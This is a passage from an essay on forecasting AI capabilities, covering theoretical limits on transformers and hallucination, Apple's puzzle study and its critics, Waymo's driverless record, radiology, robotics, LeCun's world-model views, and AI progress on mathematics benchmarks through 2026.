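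The result depends on conjectures about complexity classes that nearly all specialists accept but nobody has proved. It applies only to inputs that are long enough, so a transformer may well solve short examples. It also assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision. That assumption doesn't matter much, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the same limit for precision far beyond what is practical.

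The proof applies only to a model that answers in a single pass through its network. Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out that a model that reads its own earlier output falls outside their setup. Chatbots do this, because the software adds each new token to the text and runs the network again. If the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, each pass has to handle only one swap.

In a later paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve problems like the one with the cups if the number of written steps may grow in proportion to the length of the input. If the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the length, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time (time that also grows as a fixed power of the length). This class includes most of the problems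 that people call practical for computers.

The 2022 theorem was still useful to a forecaster. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and that this might be a weakness of simply making models larger. More parameters would not have removed the limit, but extra written steps did, and reasoning models such as o1 added them two years later. The theorem was a good reason to expect trouble with answers produced in a single pass, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a limit on language models in general. It also helps explain why reasoning in steps is still slow, since each written step has to wait for the one before it.

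### Apple's puzzles

A theorem about written steps covers what a transformer could compute with the right parameters, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple in June 2025, tested how well reasoning models used their steps in practice. It set the models four kinds of puzzle and made each one gradually larger.

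In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacked blocks. Simulators checked every move, and the researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. The reasoning models they tested, among them OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had all come out in January or February 2025.

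On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds solved almost none of the large ones. The table shows roughly where this happened in three of the puzzles.

| Puzzle | Size at which accuracy collapsed | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 to 9 disks | 127 to 511 (2ⁿ − 1 for n disks) |
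| Checker Jumping | 4 pieces of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |

Near the collapse in accuracy, the reasoning models also began to write less, although most were far below their token limit. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so that a model only had to carry it out, accuracy hardly changed. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

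Critics replied that the test had measured how much text a model could write. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary trial in which several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a short program for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi instead of listing its 32,767 moves. They were right nearly every time, in under 5,000 tokens. The comment adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but each is easy to determine. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which revisited two of the puzzles a month after the original study, likewise notes that models did especially badly when they had to produce the full solution at once.

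Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version that the models made mistakes long before they reached their output limit. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. The researchers did not accept a program as a substitute for a list of moves, because programs for these famous puzzles are probably in the training data.

Another possible explanation is that small errors add up. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, it solves a five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, with probability *p*³¹, and an eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255, with probability *p*²⁵⁵. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. If "almost perfect" means 95% of solutions were correct, the same error rate per move would still let it solve eight disks 66% of the time. But almost none of the eight-disk solutions it tried in its reasoning were right. A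 constant error rate can't account for the whole collapse, so something about the longer puzzles made each move less reliable.

The objection about River Crossing was more damaging. The original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. In the revised version, the researchers left these puzzles out and noted that most models already failed with three pairs. They suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, and they concede that how hard a puzzle is for a model depends on the model's training data as well as on the puzzle. A result for Blocks World also fits poorly with a fundamental barrier. R1's accuracy collapsed at 4 blocks when the researchers turned off the randomness in how it chooses tokens, but not until 30 when they left it on.

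The experiment is good evidence that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures, even ones they could write as programs. It is much weaker evidence about their successors, because it offers no proof like the four inequalities, which hold for any single unit however it is trained.

### Can anyone learn human behaviour from examples?

Some proofs aim to cover all future systems as well. In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues published what they called the Ingenia Theorem, from which they concluded that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by training it on examples. A reply to them, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), restates their problem. A learner receives examples of situations and the behaviour that followed. From these it must find a program *A*, within a given length, that meets the condition

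Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here *s* is a new situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B_s* is the set of behaviours acceptable in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of random choice. The margin *ε* may shrink as the problem size *n* grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. The program therefore only needs to do slightly better than guessing, and the learner may fail to find such a program most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a feasible amount of time. They reasoned that any fast method would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable.

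The argument is weak where it moves from this problem to human behaviour. A learning problem is intractable if no fast method works for every source of examples, including sources that would defeat any learner, such as a well-designed cipher. Human behaviour is one source, and it may or may not be among the hard ones. Nothing in the formal definition is specific to people either. If "behaviour" means the label a person would give a photograph, the problem has the same form, yet neural networks learn to label photographs far better than chance. To rule out human-like AI, van Rooij and colleagues would need to show that human behaviour as a whole is as hard to learn as the worst cases, and the general theorem cannot establish that.

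### Are false statements unavoidable?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as confidently as facts, an error researchers call hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no one can eliminate it. They count a model's answer as a hallucination whenever it differs from the correct answer, which is given by some computable function.

The core of such proofs is a diagonal argument, a method that goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. We can number the possible models and the questions 1, 2, 3 and so on, then choose the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 from model 2's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. The argument uses no facts about transformers or their training. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language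 Models* (2025) therefore describes the limit as independent of architecture, data and prompting, and concludes that developers should try to reduce and manage hallucinations, with help from external sources and human checks.

This is a sensible policy, but the theorem is not the best reason for it. The proof defines the "correct" answers after listing the models, so that each model gets something wrong. It therefore doesn't show that a model must be wrong about medicine or the capital of France. It also gives no error rate. A model that failed only on questions longer than any book would satisfy the theorem, but nobody would ever see it fail. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this point in the title of their paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, and add in the subtitle that the theoretical result cannot explain the problems that models have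 in practice.

Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), argue that a model need not hallucinate, because it can decline to answer. They disagree with Xu and colleagues largely over the definition of hallucination. "I don't know" counts as a failure if the only acceptable output is the correct answer, but not if a hallucination is a false statement. Under the second definition, a model that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is useless. The diagonal argument does not address the practical question of how many questions a model can answer while keeping its errors rare. Scoring rules also affect the result. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model that guesses will on average score higher than one that says "I don't know".

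### Would the proof also rule out the human brain?

A useful way to test such a proof is to find the assumption that limits it to a particular design, then check whether the same reasoning would rule out the human brain. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so any argument implying that no physical system could learn or reason as people do is wrong somewhere.

Minsky and Papert doubted that a perceptron with no structure suited to its task could learn anything difficult. They expected the objection that people seem able to learn almost anything, and answered that brains have far more structure than perceptrons, that culture adds more, and that people take years to become such general learners. This reply is reasonable, but it also means that their theorems set no limit on networks with a better structure.

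The brain also seems to have something like the transformer's limit. When shown two tangled spirals, most people can't see at a glance whether the drawing is one line or two, so they trace it with a finger. People, like language models, can solve more problems by taking more steps. The argument from the Ingenia Theorem fits the human case less well, because a child learns human behaviour partly from examples. A defender can say that evolution gave the child a head start, but evolution also had to find that head start in a feasible amount of time. The diagonal argument is consistent with what people can do, but only because it applies to them too. If a computer could in principle simulate a person's brain, then there is some set of questions that the person will not answer perfectly, which is unsurprising.

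A proof that limits every computer will therefore limit people as well, unless the brain does something that no computer can simulate. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that it does, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). They started from Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931, which covers any consistent set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and that a computer could apply. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true but that the system cannot prove. Lucas reasoned that any machine is equivalent to some such system, so it cannot prove its own G, but a human mathematician can see that G is true. He concluded that the mathematician is not a machine.

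The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave early on, is that the mathematician has proved only that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove that too. To assert G itself, the mathematician must know that the system is consistent. Nobody could check this for a system complicated enough to match a human mind, and it might not even be true of mathematicians' own reasoning, since they sometimes contradict themselves. Language models also don't fit Lucas's picture of a consistent theorem-prover, because they make mistakes.

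Even if the argument worked, it would have little bearing on forecasts of capability. It concerns the task of recognising a particular machine's Gödel sentence, which for a large neural network would be far too long for anyone to read. Penrose saw that the brain would need some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he proposed that it involves quantum gravity. His proposal has not persuaded most physicists and neuroscientists, and no experiment has shown that the brain uses such a process.

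## Self-driving cars and robots

*The New Division of Labor* (2004), by the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, gives a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that is hard to automate. A truck driver making the turn responds to a constant stream of sights and sounds, and Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering a set of rules that would reproduce what the driver does. Their doubt was a practical one, and nobody has ever proved that a computer cannot drive a car. They chose a good example, since Nathaniel Fairfield, an engineer at the self-driving company Waymo, calls such turns "one of the trickiest things you can do in driving" in Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*.

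Waymo's cars now make that turn every day in more than a dozen American cities, so forecasters in 2004 were too pessimistic about driving. By 2016 they were too optimistic, and the cars arrived years later than much of the industry had promised.

### From the desert to public roads

The first major contest for driverless vehicles seemed to support Levy and Murnane. In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles. But in October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. Two years later, six vehicles completed a third contest, held in a mock town with other traffic.

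Stanford's car, Stanley, measured the ground just ahead with lasers, learned what drivable terrain looked like to its camera, and then searched for similar terrain further away. Its engineers did not write a rule for every kind of ground. Levy and Murnane had assumed that someone would need to find the rules, much as Frey and Osborne did later. Levy (2021), a different Levy who writes about truck drivers, notes that machine learning has made it less important for a task to be clearly definable.

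Google started its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, in 2009. In October 2010, six years after the book was published, Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with a person ready to take over.

### Four promises

After a decade of such progress, several people who ran car and taxi companies expected the rest to follow within a few years.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
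|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk of Tesla: complete autonomy in about two years | In late 2017 Waymo had only just begun testing cars with an empty driver's seat, in a suburb of Phoenix |
| August 2016 | Ford: a mass-produced taxi without steering wheel or pedals in service in 2021 | Ford never launched one, and Argo AI, the self-driving company it had backed, closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer of Lyft: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
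| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

All of these forecasters had something to sell, so their errors may reflect marketing more than expert judgement. But they could also point to working prototypes.

"Complete autonomy" also needs a definition. The car industry calls a vehicle Level 4 if it can drive itself without supervision under certain conditions, such as within a particular area, and Level 5 if it can do so under all conditions. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of its own research, classes Waymo's cars as Level 4 and notes that Level 5 vehicles do not yet exist. Read literally, Musk's 2015 forecast has still not come true.

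### Waymo's record

Driverless cars kept spreading after Argo AI closed, so giving up on them then would also have been a mistake. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. Company figures cited in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) show that its driverless mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, or about eight doublings in four years. In September 2026 Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

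eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, and projects that the same growth would bring a million by early 2026. The actual figure was a little over half of that. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026. Even a trend that had held for two years gave a poor forecast for the third. The service is also less efficient than the ride counts suggest, because nearly half the miles it now drives carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

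The safety figures come from Waymo and from IIHS, which American car insurers fund. Waymo must report its crashes to the federal government, but human drivers leave many minor ones unreported, so a raw comparison would be unfair to Waymo. For the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo instead counts every crash with a reported injury and raises the human figure to allow for injuries that people don't report.

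| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 220.6 million, up to March 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Any with a reported injury | Any that a person would probably report to the police |
| Waymo, per million miles | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.91 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the IIHS rates per million miles. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 64 crashes, the usual 95% range for Waymo's true rate is about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, well below the human rate. The results differ by city, though. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes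 in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes there, and Waymo weights its figures for human drivers towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

Waymo's cars were in 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, the figure most relevant to the left turn. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in about 340 such crashes over the same distance.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that much of the benefit comes from automatic emergency braking, which human drivers can have too. That would mean the driving software deserves less of the credit, but it doesn't undermine the finding that the cars crash less. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist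 at Carnegie Mellon, adds that such totals can understate unusual failures and traffic jams. The published comparison also leaves out motorways, where Waymo has had trouble recently.

### Why good demonstrations misled

Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake about once every 1,000 miles. A passenger on a ten-mile ride has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Human drivers in the IIHS study crashed about once every 246,000 miles, and a car that reliable would complete a ten-mile ride without a mistake 99.996% of the time. A single ride, or even ten, would usually not reveal which car was safer.

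A car that fails once every 1,000 miles must become 246 times as reliable to fail only once every 246,000 miles, which takes almost eight doublings (eight would make it 256 times as reliable). That would take about eight years if reliability doubles every year, or about four if it doubles every six months. The number of doublings also depends on how reliable the car is required to be.

| Standard | Miles per event | Doublings from one in 1,000 |
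|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, crashes likely to reach the police | 246,000 | 7.9 |
| Waymo, same crashes | 781,000 | 9.6 |
| Human drivers, crashes with a serious injury or death | 4.3 million | 12.1 |
| Human drivers, deaths | 92 million | 16.5 |

The calculation is too strict because it counts every failure as a crash. If only one failure in ten caused a crash, fewer than five doublings would be enough to match human drivers on the first row. Even so, the car would need to become about 25 times as reliable after it had impressed its passengers. Computer scientists rarely expect such reliability from language models. The stricter measure used by METR, a research organisation, is the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times in five.

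The doublings also become harder because engineers fix the common problems first. A car might have ten kinds of problem that each occur once in 10,000 miles, and a thousand rarer kinds that each occur once in ten million. The ten common kinds together would cause a failure every 1,000 miles, and the thousand rare ones together would cause one every 10,000. Fixing the ten common kinds would make the car eleven times as reliable, which would look like rapid progress. But a thousand separate problems would remain, and a test car would have to drive ten million miles on average to meet any particular one. Engineers can test some of these in simulation, but only those they have thought of.

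In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its motorways after three of them entered an active construction zone, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега (*Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*, 2026). The next day another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended paid motorway trips in every city where it offered them. Its cars had driven more than 200 million miles on city streets, but that had not established how they would behave on motorways.

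Proving reliability takes time too. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Waymo's much larger fleet, which now drives four million miles a week, would need about 16 months. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026), Waymo had driven 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, which was still too few to analyse fatal crashes separately.

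### Does the outside world set a speed limit?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks much of what AI still has to learn will resemble driving. He debated this in April 2025 with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He accepts that systems can learn to handle rare cases without anyone writing code for each one, but he expects much of that learning to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. Developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

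Narayanan also stresses the consequences of errors. He found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop on the web, because a poor paragraph does less harm than a wrong purchase. On the road, errors can do enormous harm. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that were enough to shut down self-driving programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise vehicle later dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path.

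Cotra replies that AI systems may learn most of what they need where practice is easy to get, in games, computer code and simulations, and then apply it to other tasks. She suggests that after ten million practice runs in video games, a system might need only 10,000 long examples of real legal work instead of ten million. She also disputes that unreliability has to be reduced case by case. Current systems may lack one or two general skills, such as noticing and correcting their own mistakes, and gaining those skills could make them more reliable at many tasks at once.

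Narayanan conceded that this is logically possible, though he thought it less likely. He said he would change his mind if developers produced a real-world ability, such as self-driving, mostly in the laboratory. He would also change his mind if they built an agent that could shop reliably, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell.

Waymo's history partly supports both Narayanan and Cotra. The project took eleven years, and a great deal of driving on real roads, to reach its first public driverless service, as Narayanan would expect. But experience from earlier cities must have carried over to later ones, because Waymo (2026) reports 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. Cotra's argument requires much broader transfer than this, since going from driving in Phoenix to driving in Atlanta is a far smaller step than going from video games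 to law.

Cotra adds that regulated professions such as medicine may adopt AI last, but harmful uses of AI do not have to wait for a regulator. Even if Narayanan is right about the speed limit, it only delays a capability. A ten-year delay would make most forecasts for 2030 wrong, but a forecast for 2060 could easily accommodate it.

### The radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a forecast that went wrong in another way. He said people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, although he allowed that it might take ten. The next year a Stanford group reported a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists. American regulators have since cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology.

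Hospitals nevertheless kept hiring radiologists. Deena Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. One reason she gives is that most products look for one kind of finding in one kind of image, and many do worse outside the hospitals where they were trained. Another is that radiologists in one set of records from three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on things like talking to other doctors and supervising scans. Doctors may also order more images when each one takes less time to read.

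Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He was partly right about that, because the networks did match specialists on some tests. But doing well on a test of pneumonia detection is not the same as doing a radiologist's job, just as passing the bar exam is not the same as practicing law. Forecasting jobs from capabilities requires knowing which tasks make up the job and how employers and patients will respond when some of those tasks become cheap.

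### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon. He wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

He explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built that experience into large parts of the human brain. We see and move without conscious effort, so we don't notice how much work the brain is doing. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because evolution has had little time to make them good at it. Erdil gives the same reason for expecting AI to do well at science.

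The explanation is plausible, but the pattern is less general than it sounds. People cite the paradox for tasks where humans and machines differ most, and forget tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. A simpler explanation for part of today's difference is that developers can train a language model on trillions of words that people have already written, while nobody has kept a comparable record of how hands grip, push and slip. If missing data is the main obstacle, robots could improve quickly once companies collect enough of it, as Waymo did for driving. But robots may take much longer to catch up through data alone if Moravec is right about how much of our physical skill comes from evolution.

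Independent tests in 2025 showed that robots still often failed at everyday tasks. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried π0, a general-purpose model for robot arms from the company Physical Intelligence, on everyday objects in their own laboratory. Without extra training, it succeeded at simple tasks roughly 20% to 50% of the time. It often moved sensibly towards the right object but then failed to finish the task. Later that year, the Stanford-run BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks.

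These results are far below the standard that driverless cars had to meet, but household robots could become useful at a much lower level of reliability, because dropping a sock does less harm than failing to detect a cyclist. As with the Winograd sentences, low scores are weak evidence of how soon high ones will follow.

### The object on the table

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks robots lag for a deeper reason. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Anyone knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text explains this, so even an imaginary "GPT-5000" would never learn it if trained only on text.

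By 2023 people were posting correct answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. LeCun's example had been public for a year, so a model could have learned the answer from discussions of it. But current models also answer many variations on it, with trays, carts and tablecloths, and it is unlikely that each one appeared in their training data. Like Bar-Hillel with the toy box, LeCun overlooked that a model can infer many facts that writers seldom state.

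LeCun's broader argument doesn't depend on the table. A model that can describe what will happen to the object may still be unable to predict in detail how it will slide, or to control an arm that catches it. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses why LeCun thinks prediction works for text and not for the physical world. He says he was surprised by how well it works for text. He had spent at least ten years trying it on video because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything".

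He argues that the difference lies in the number of possible outcomes. A language model assigns probabilities to only about 100,000 possible tokens. A small black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has 256^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. No model can assign a probability to each one separately. Most of the detail in a real video, such as the movement of individual leaves, also can't be predicted from earlier frames.

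LeCun proposes instead to train a network to discard the details it cannot predict and predict the rest. Astronomers similarly predict a planet's path without tracking its weather. LeCun wants to build this into a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. A machine with such a model could simulate different series of actions and choose the one that leads to its goal. He says a pure language model does no such search. It also fails on unusual questions that its training did not cover, much as driverless cars struggle on unusual roads.

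Some of LeCun's argument is open to challenge. Video generators already produce convincing scenes without listing every possible frame, although those scenes may still get the physics wrong. Developers also train current models on images and video, not only text. LeCun replies that cutting video into token-like pieces doesn't work very well, and that models which generate many answers and pick the best do only a primitive kind of search. He describes some of those systems as no longer pure language models. Limiting his claim to pure language models makes it easier to defend but less useful to a forecaster, since developers can add whatever the pure model lacks, just as they added layers to the perceptron.

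LeCun has a stake in the outcome, as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a company named after the kind of AI he wants to build. He says that current systems do not come close to animals in understanding the physical world or in planning, and that a few conceptual breakthroughs are still missing. But he has "no question" that machines will at some point be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He disagrees with the developers of language models about which design will achieve this and how soon.

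## Mathematics from 2021 to 2026

LeCun's forecast about the table had no date or score, so people can still argue over whether it failed. Forecasts about AI and mathematics are easier to judge. Since 2021, several groups have predicted how well an AI system would do on a particular test by a particular date, and most of them underestimated the result.

### The MATH benchmark

In March 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. A typical problem takes several steps to solve and has a short answer, which a program checks against the answer key. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

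The best model, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on mathematics, scored 6.9%. GPT-3, more than a hundred times as large but without that training, scored 5.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that if the trend with size continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, whereas GPT-3 has fewer than 10¹². They concluded that real progress would take better algorithms and not just larger models.

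Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley who had helped create the benchmark, then paid for a forecasting contest. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) describes the contest, which ran on the platform Hypermind in August 2021. Experienced forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. The third tested how well a system recognizes hand movements in short videos, and the fourth tested how well it classifies small photographs altered slightly to fool it.

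| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered photographs (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had considered the MATH and MMLU results very unlikely, even though they expected faster progress than Steinhardt did. In 2021, he was surprised that they predicted a score above 50% on MATH by June 2025. Models reached that score three years early.

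The best published score rose in a single jump when Google published its model Minerva in the last days of June 2022. Until then it was still 6.9%, and if the contest had closed a week earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. To make Minerva, Google took an existing language model with 540 billion parameters, which scored 8.8%, and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. That raised the score to 33.6%. The rest of the gain came from having the model write many solutions to each problem and choosing the most common answer. Hendrycks and colleagues were right that size alone would not be enough, but the other improvements needed turned out to be fairly simple.

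Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that the best scores by June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH, originally forecast to reach 21% by that date, and 86.4% on MMLU. After the first miss, Steinhardt had made new forecasts in a one-hour meeting with his research group. These were fairly accurate, and the crowd forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters again underestimated progress, especially on MMLU. MATH scores were no longer near zero by then, so forecasters could extrapolate from recent results. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on a sample of 500 MATH problems.

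### The Olympiad and FrontierMath

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a harder test because it requires complete written proofs. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth 42 points in total. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments) debated their predictions. The experts' median prediction for when an AI system would win a gold medal at the Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035.

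In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. A year earlier, DeepMind had reached only silver. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the system took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025, both systems read the problems in English and kept to the time limit.

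The experts had put the probability of a gold medal by the end of 2025 at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%. One miss proves little, since events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen, but the tournament also included questions on MATH, MMLU and a reading test. Across the four questions, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

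Meanwhile, mathematicians were writing harder tests. FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, uses unpublished problems with answers that a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, had 50 research-level problems when Epoch introduced it in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated after Astra solved the last problem that no AI system had solved before.

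The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch corrected the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. The errors can explain only part of the gap. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a perfect system would have scored 58%, far more than 5%. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, which is a reason to want other evidence of what its models can do.

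### From old solutions to new proofs

Research mathematics provides some of that evidence, though an early claim was false. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, the model had only found published solutions that the maintainer of a list of Erdős's problems had missed. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought then that AI was most useful for speeding up work such as literature searches.

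In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on it, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, and OpenAI denied it. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results.

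International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group of results answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of them. According to OpenAI, most results took a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, because OpenAI has released neither the model nor the prompts.

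Not all the results have been fully checked. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen more manuscripts. Accounts differ on whether its own audit or outside experts found the mistakes.

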